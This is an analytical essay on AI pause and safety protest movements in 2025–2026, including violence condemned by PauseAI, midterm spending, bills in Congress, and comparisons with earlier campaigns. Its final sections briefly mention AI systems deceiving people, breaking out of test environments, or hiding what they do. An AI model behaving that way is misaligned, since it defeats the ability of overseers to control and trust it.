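In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist linked to Stop AI allegedly made a threat. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had reportedly written online about extinction risk from AI and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

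Safety groups had already tried to distance themselves from violent language. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted ways with its head of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, because of a podcast in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted his words.

There is hardly any evidence on how the attack affected public opinion. Transformer quotes Instagram users who cheered it under their own names, but people who approve of an attack are more likely to post about it than people who are disgusted by it. PauseAI gained its tens of thousands of new supporters five months later, so the attack did not stop the movement from growing, though it could have put off some potential supporters. Research on radical flanks does not help much, because most of the encouraging results concern protesters who blocked roads,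 not people who tried to hurt someone.

Transformer suggests that a larger movement might reduce the danger by giving angry people something useful to do, and notes that decades of climate activism led to few attacks on oil executives. This is plausible, but a group that tells the public everyone may soon die will sometimes reach people who take that as a reason for violence. The man arrested in April had already found PauseAI.

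### The midterms

Both sides of the AI debate spent heavily on the American midterm elections of November 2026, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but may not coordinate with candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, opposes most regulation, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) counts $27.9 million spent by that side and $44.4 million by groups that want stricter rules. Gage divides the groups that want stricter rules into an AI safety faction, which includes a group backed by Anthropic, and AI populists, who are angrier about corporate power.

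Fortune (2026) looked at 35 elections and concluded that AI companies got very little for their money in the primaries, whichever side they were on. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by the industry's super PACs lost in November. Two populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, together tried to defeat eleven candidates, all of whom lost.

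These results are less impressive than they sound. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements, and a group choosing whom to oppose in such a year can pick candidates who are already likely to lose. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that more people said the same about corruption, the cost of living and other issues. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which would gain from a claim that AI had decided the election, so there is some reason to trust their caution.

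Local votes on data centres are better evidence, because people were voting on the issue itself. The industry lost 40 of 41 such votes, across ten states. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Such bans could slow AI development more than anything PauseAI has done so far, although companies may build elsewhere. Opponents mostly complain about electricity bills, water and noise, so a developer who solved those problems might win them over without making AI any safer.

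### The bills in Congress

Hashim thinks the election made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it. By early December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let officials limit how fast AI capabilities grow, but it had only one Republican backer.

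Policy experts had been proposing tests and licences of this kind for years, so the insiders can claim credit for much of the content. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to the protesters' demand. It would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026 and announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so Coxon's warning can't have prompted it. The meeting may have contributed, though Sanders had been attacking powerful companies for decades.

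### Campaigns, incidents and job fears

Public support for limits on AI predates the protests. In October 2023, when PauseAI was tiny, a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI found that 60% of Britons supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Since then, people have had more reasons to worry. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* mentions that Microsoft offered buyouts to 60,000 employees and that over a third of graduates in one survey thought AI was threatening their career prospects. Campaigners did not cause the layoffs or the hacking incidents, and people would probably have turned somewhat against AI even without protests.

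Company staff probably did more than protesters to bring about the change in September. After Coxon resigned, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". Within a week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and Altman had warned of losing control of the future to AI. Trazzi had asked for something similar in March and got no such response. Like the Chicago scientists who warned about the atomic bomb, the staff had credibility that outsiders lacked, and they also had the press's attention.

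Safety-minded staff disagree about whether to leave AI companies. Coxon left, as did David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, but Hubinger stayed. In October the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged other safety-minded staff to leave. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a wider dispute over whether to persuade all developers to stop advancing AI or to make sure that the most responsible ones stay ahead. Keeping the most responsible companies ahead requires trusting them, and their lobbying gives some reason for doubt. A month after Amodei's call to slow down, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already there.

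The protest groups' clearest achievement is that they already existed when the warnings came. People who were frightened in September could join PauseAI the same day, and Laiba Rehman, a student who had put her degree on hold to volunteer for it, could help organise an emergency protest. But the groups have not yet found a way to get most of their new supporters to protest. To estimate the groups' effect on opinion or law, researchers would need to compare places that had the same news but stronger or weaker campaigns, as Hungerman and Moorthy did for Earth Day using differences in local weather.

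## What the movements share and where they differ from technology risk

The AI protest groups are only a few years old, but earlier campaigns give a rough guide to how long success takes. In the table, a binding success is the first law, treaty or official decision that gave a campaign a main part of what it wanted. The rows run from fastest to slowest, followed by two campaigns that never won.

| Campaign | First organised effort | First binding success | Years | Main tactic | Outside opening | Main opponents | Known harms |
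|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pill warnings, US | 1969 | 1970, patient leaflet | 1 | Disrupting hearings | A sympathetic senator | Doctors, drug companies | Possible unwanted pregnancies |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1976, NIH guidelines | 3 | Scientists' moratorium | NIH control of grants | Some biologists | Delayed research |
| CFCs, US | 1974 | 1978, ban on most sprays | 4 | Publicity, consumer pressure | Cheap substitutes | Chemical companies | None clear |
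| Pollution, US | 1962 | 1970, Clean Air Act | 8 | Publicity, Earth Day | Nixon's rivalry with Muskie | Car makers, other industry | Later lawsuits against useful projects |
| Nuclear tests | 1954 | 1963, partial test ban | 9 | Petitions, expert talks | Cuban missile crisis | Weapons scientists | Complacency as tests moved underground |
| GM crops, EU | About 1985 | 1999, halt to approvals | 14 | Pressure on supermarkets | Mad cow disease | Seed companies | Slower spread of useful crops |
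| Slave trade, Britain | 1787 | 1807, ban | 20 | Petitions, lobbying | New ministry | Planters, slave traders | Deaths of Sierra Leone settlers |
| Nuclear power, Germany | 1975 | 2002, phase-out law | 27 | Site occupations, a new party | Greens in government | Utilities | Deaths from coal pollution |
| Neoliberalism, Britain | 1947 | 1979, first Thatcher reforms | 32 | Think tanks | Inflation | Keynesians, unions | Higher inequality (cause disputed) |
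| Climate, US | 1988 | 2022, clean-energy law | 34 | Lobbying, then protest | Democratic control of Congress | Fossil-fuel companies | Partisan split (cause disputed) |
| Women's vote, US | 1848 | 1920, constitutional amendment | 72 | State campaigns, lobbying, pickets | War, 1918 elections | Liquor industry, southern politicians | Exclusion of Black suffragists |
| Nuclear Freeze, US | 1980 | None | – | Referendums, marches | Fear of Reagan's build-up | Reagan administration | None clear |
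| Feminists against IVF | 1984 | None | – | Conferences, research | None | Doctors, patients | Alienated infertile women |

The Scientific Revolution is missing because its members did not ask for any laws, and population control is missing because governments sponsored it almost from the start. Some dates are judgement calls. For example, American environmentalism starts with Rachel Carson's book because no single organisation marks its beginning.

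### How long success took

The median delay among the eleven winners is 14 years. It rises to 20 years if we include the two campaigns that never won and treat their delays as longer than any other. For the nine campaigns about a particular technology (counting fossil fuels as one), the median is 14 years with the two failures and 9 years without them. All these numbers are probably too low, because people tend to forget failed campaigns and most never get onto a list like this.

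The start date matters more than anything else. If we count from the start of the last wave of activity before each success, the median falls to four years, with or without the two failures. Those waves began in 1806 for the slave trade, 1910 for American suffrage, 1969 for pollution, 1973 for neoliberalism, 1974 for recombinant DNA, 1996 for GM crops, 1998 for German nuclear power and 2018 for the climate. Both figures are useful. Groups often prepared for many years and then won quickly, but a campaigner in the middle of a wave can't tell whether it is the last.

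Counting from PauseAI's founding in 2023, the median of 14 years ends in 2037 and the median of 20 years in 2043. Four years from the surge of September 2026 would be late 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead gives a 60% chance that this happens by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. On that forecast, even a campaign that takes four years from September 2026 would probably succeed only after AI had reached this point.

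Passing it would not in itself be a catastrophe. The forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out any slowdown that campaigners might cause. And they change often. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that between April 2025 and January 2026 one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for human-level AI from 2028 to about the end of 2030. Within months he had moved his date for the coding milestone the other way, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Campaigners who plan around a single year will probably have to change their plans.

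By the table's standard, the inside game arguably succeeded in 2024, when the EU adopted its AI Act, which shows how little a first success can mean. Britain, for example, banned the slave trade 26 years before it passed a law to end slavery.

### Studies of many movements

The sociologist William Gamson took a random sample of 53 American groups that challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether the authorities came to accept each group as legitimate, and whether it won new advantages for the people it spoke for. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) summarises the results. Groups with a single demand did better, as did centralised, bureaucratic groups without factions. Groups also won more often if they used disruption or violence, and less often if they suffered violence.

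Several researchers reanalysed Gamson's data and mostly agreed with him. Two found that groups did better if they did not try to remove their opponents from power. But Jack Goldstone used the same 53 groups to argue in 1980 that organisation and tactics had made no difference and that national crises explained when groups won, according to *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements* (Giugni 2008). The finding on violence is also shaky. Violent strikes succeeded less often than peaceful ones in Italy between 1878 and 1903, but a study of French strikes found the opposite.

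Activists more often cite Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 and found that the nonviolent ones were about twice as likely to succeed. Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of its population took part in a single peak event, such as a mass demonstration. In Britain that would be about 2.4 million people, roughly 2,400 times the highest attendance estimate for PauseAI's largest march.

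AI campaigners have little reason to aim for 3.5% of the population. The campaigns in the data were attempts to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence, and Commons Library reports Chenoweth's warning that the rule may not apply to movements for reform. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) also gives a counterexample, Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014, which failed although more than 6% of the population had joined it. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Alexei Anisin thinks the data omit some failed nonviolent uprisings, according to *3.5% rule* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) asks under what circumstances so many people would be able to protest peacefully; a government that allows it may already be weak.

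Reviews of ordinary policy-making are closer to what AI campaigners need, but they seem to disagree. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, gathered 45 articles from leading sociology journals, covering 54 cases of a movement trying to influence the state. They judged the movement's influence strong in 18 cases, moderate in 20, and weak, absent or harmful in the other 16. But researchers mostly study the largest movements. Only 3 of 24 analyses of labour, Black civil rights and feminism found little or no influence, compared with 13 of 30 for all other movements.

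Paul Burstein is more pessimistic. *The Determinants of Public Policy* (2020), his review of research on public opinion, interest groups, party strength and other supposed causes of policy, found that more often than not they had no effect. His later review, *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024), covers articles from 68 journals and found that in most cases neither the public nor advocates influenced policy. These findings can be reconciled with those of Amenta and colleagues, who counted whether a famous movement had any effect, while Burstein counted how often each supposed cause did. A study can also miss a real effect because it measures advocacy badly. In *What the Public Wants and What It Gets*, Burstein looked at a random sample of proposals in Congress and found that most attracted hardly any political activity, and that the public mainly gets its way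 on the few issues it notices. AI is now one of those issues, which is an advantage.

Amenta and colleagues also list the kinds of policy that movements find hardest to change, including military matters and issues where a lot of money or power is at stake. AI falls into both categories. Movements had the most influence on getting an issue onto the agenda and less on what happened next. One reason is that a message that recruits members can put off legislators. In 1934 the Townsend Plan, a campaign for old-age pensions, gained almost a million members by promising $200 a month. Its opponents then used that figure against the much more modest bills the campaign was backing in Congress.

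Social Change Lab reviewed research on protest in 2022 and concluded that large protest movements had shifted votes by one to six percentage points. It deliberately chose unusually influential movements, and it thinks most protest movements achieve little. In *Do Protests Work?*, Dickens (2025) checked the review's claims against five natural experiments. One was the Earth Day study, and most of the others also compared rainy and dry places. For example, rain on the Tea Party's protests in 2009 cut the Republican vote at a later election by about one percentage point. Dickens discarded a similar study of Black Lives Matter because rain a month before the protests began seemed to predict votes almost as well as rain during them.

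Dickens concluded with 90% confidence that protests work in some contexts, and disclosed donating to PauseAI US. But these experiments mostly measured votes. The evidence that protest changes policy is weaker, as Animal Charity Evaluators points out, and votes help only if a candidate offers what the protesters want.

### Harrison's comparison of restrained technologies

In *The Coming Wave*, the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, always spread eventually. Harrison replies that this is the wrong comparison, because a few individual inventors developed electricity and the printing press, while a handful of rich companies are developing AI during a contest between the United States and China. Harrison therefore looked for technologies with forces behind them and reasons for restraint like those for AI, and estimated how much protest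 had raised the chance of each outcome.

| Outcome | Percentage points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Stricter British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| European halt to GM approvals | 30–50 |
| German nuclear phase-out, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, another geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| National CFC bans, late 1970s | 5–25 |
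| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandoning its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter ozone treaty from 1990 | 1–10 |

SCoPEx was a Harvard project to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. In 2021 its researchers planned a test flight in Sweden that would not have released any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people, and several environmental groups wrote an open letter against it, and about a month later Harvard's advisory committee put the flight on hold. Harrison thinks this shows that people can be persuaded to care about an uncertain, distant catastrophe, since the press covered the story of Indigenous people resisting a rich university. But universities give in more easily than companies, so the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities did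 much more of the leading research.

In 1989, a movement in Kazakhstan led by the poet Olzhas Suleimenov forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for that year. Harrison uses this as evidence that activists can influence policy on a strategic technology. However, people who object to nuclear tests near their homes may not object to their country having nuclear weapons, and the United States also paid Kazakhstan to dismantle the weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union in 1991.

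Harrison concludes that military rivalry and corporate lobbying don't always prevent restraint, that public pressure helps experts working inside government, and that a visible accident or discovery often helps. These claims are reasonable if they only mean that such things can happen. They can't show how often protest works, because Harrison picked technologies that had been restrained and spent only a few hours on most of them. The highest estimate, for British climate policy, also looks generous, since ministers had asked for advice on a stricter target before Extinction Rebellion's first big protests.

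Part of the comparison is out of date. In 2023 Harrison noted that the technology giants behind AI were worth far more than the big oil companies, but was reassured that individual AI developers had much less to spend. Harrison valued Anthropic at about $5 billion. Three years later, the shares its founders had promised to give away were worth more than twenty times that amount.

### How AI differs

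Most of the harm that AI campaigners fear has not happened yet. The campaign to protect the ozone layer is the closest precedent, because the United States banned most CFC sprays seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. Governments do sometimes act on forecasts. But chemists could test the reactions in a laboratory, and the ban cost very little. The much more expensive treaty came after the hole was reported. AI companies can test whether their systems deceive people or break out of a test environment, but no experiment can show that such behaviour would end in extinction.

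Women led the campaign for the vote, and enslaved people rebelled, but AI catastrophe has no existing victims who could lead a movement against it. The Nuclear Freeze campaign had none either, yet it brought up to a million people to Central Park, so people will march against a danger that has not hurt them. The campaign did not win a freeze, and it is unclear whether having victims to lead it would have helped. Illustrators and office workers do have grievances against AI now and could lead a broader campaign, but a law that satisfied them might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

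The benefits of AI are a more serious problem. Fossil fuels are the best comparison, since nearly everyone uses them, and their history is discouraging. American campaigners spent 34 years getting a law that mostly paid people to use something else, and Congress soon repealed much of it. Germany gave up a useful technology, but its voters could hardly see what they lost. AI campaigners have one advantage, because a pause on new models is more like refusing new oil licences than taxing petrol.

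AI also changes faster than most laws. Biologists working with recombinant DNA handled this problem well by pausing early and then letting the NIH revise its rules as evidence came in. An AI regulator with similar freedom could probably keep up better than a legislature. But the NIH was loosening its rules because the danger turned out to be small. Nobody in that case had to tighten rules every few months for companies that had already spent billions on their next model, which would be much harder.

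Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent for competition between states. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, yet they agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, limited missile defences and later scrapped a whole class of missiles, so rivalry doesn't make agreement impossible. But they signed these treaties after both had large arsenals, and the Baruch Plan, which tried to stop the race at the beginning, failed. Sweden's decision not to build a bomb is only partly encouraging, because it did nothing to restrain the countries that already had one. Inspectors would also find a hidden AI project harder to detect than a missile or a nuclear test.

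A few companies dominate AI, as a few dominated CFC production. This can help regulators, who have fewer companies to watch. DuPont eventually supported limits on CFCs, but it had substitutes to sell, and AI companies have nothing comparable to sell instead of more capable AI. The campaign against GM crops is better evidence that activists can beat companies that don't want to compromise. Those activists succeeded by putting pressure on supermarkets. AI companies don't depend on any one group of customers in the same way, although the fights over data centres suggest that local planning decisions may be a similar weak point.

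Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, and some think extinction is very unlikely. In the 1950s scientists also disagreed about fallout, mainly over how much illness small doses of radiation would cause. The St Louis tooth survey did not settle that question, but it showed that strontium-90 was building up in children, and governments banned atmospheric tests while scientists were still arguing about illness. AI researchers could likewise give the public something to follow by publishing regular counts of how often AI systems escape their limits or hide what they are doing. These counts would be less persuasive than the tooth survey, because everyone already agreed that enough radiation kills people, whereas experts still disagree about whether AI could kill everyone.
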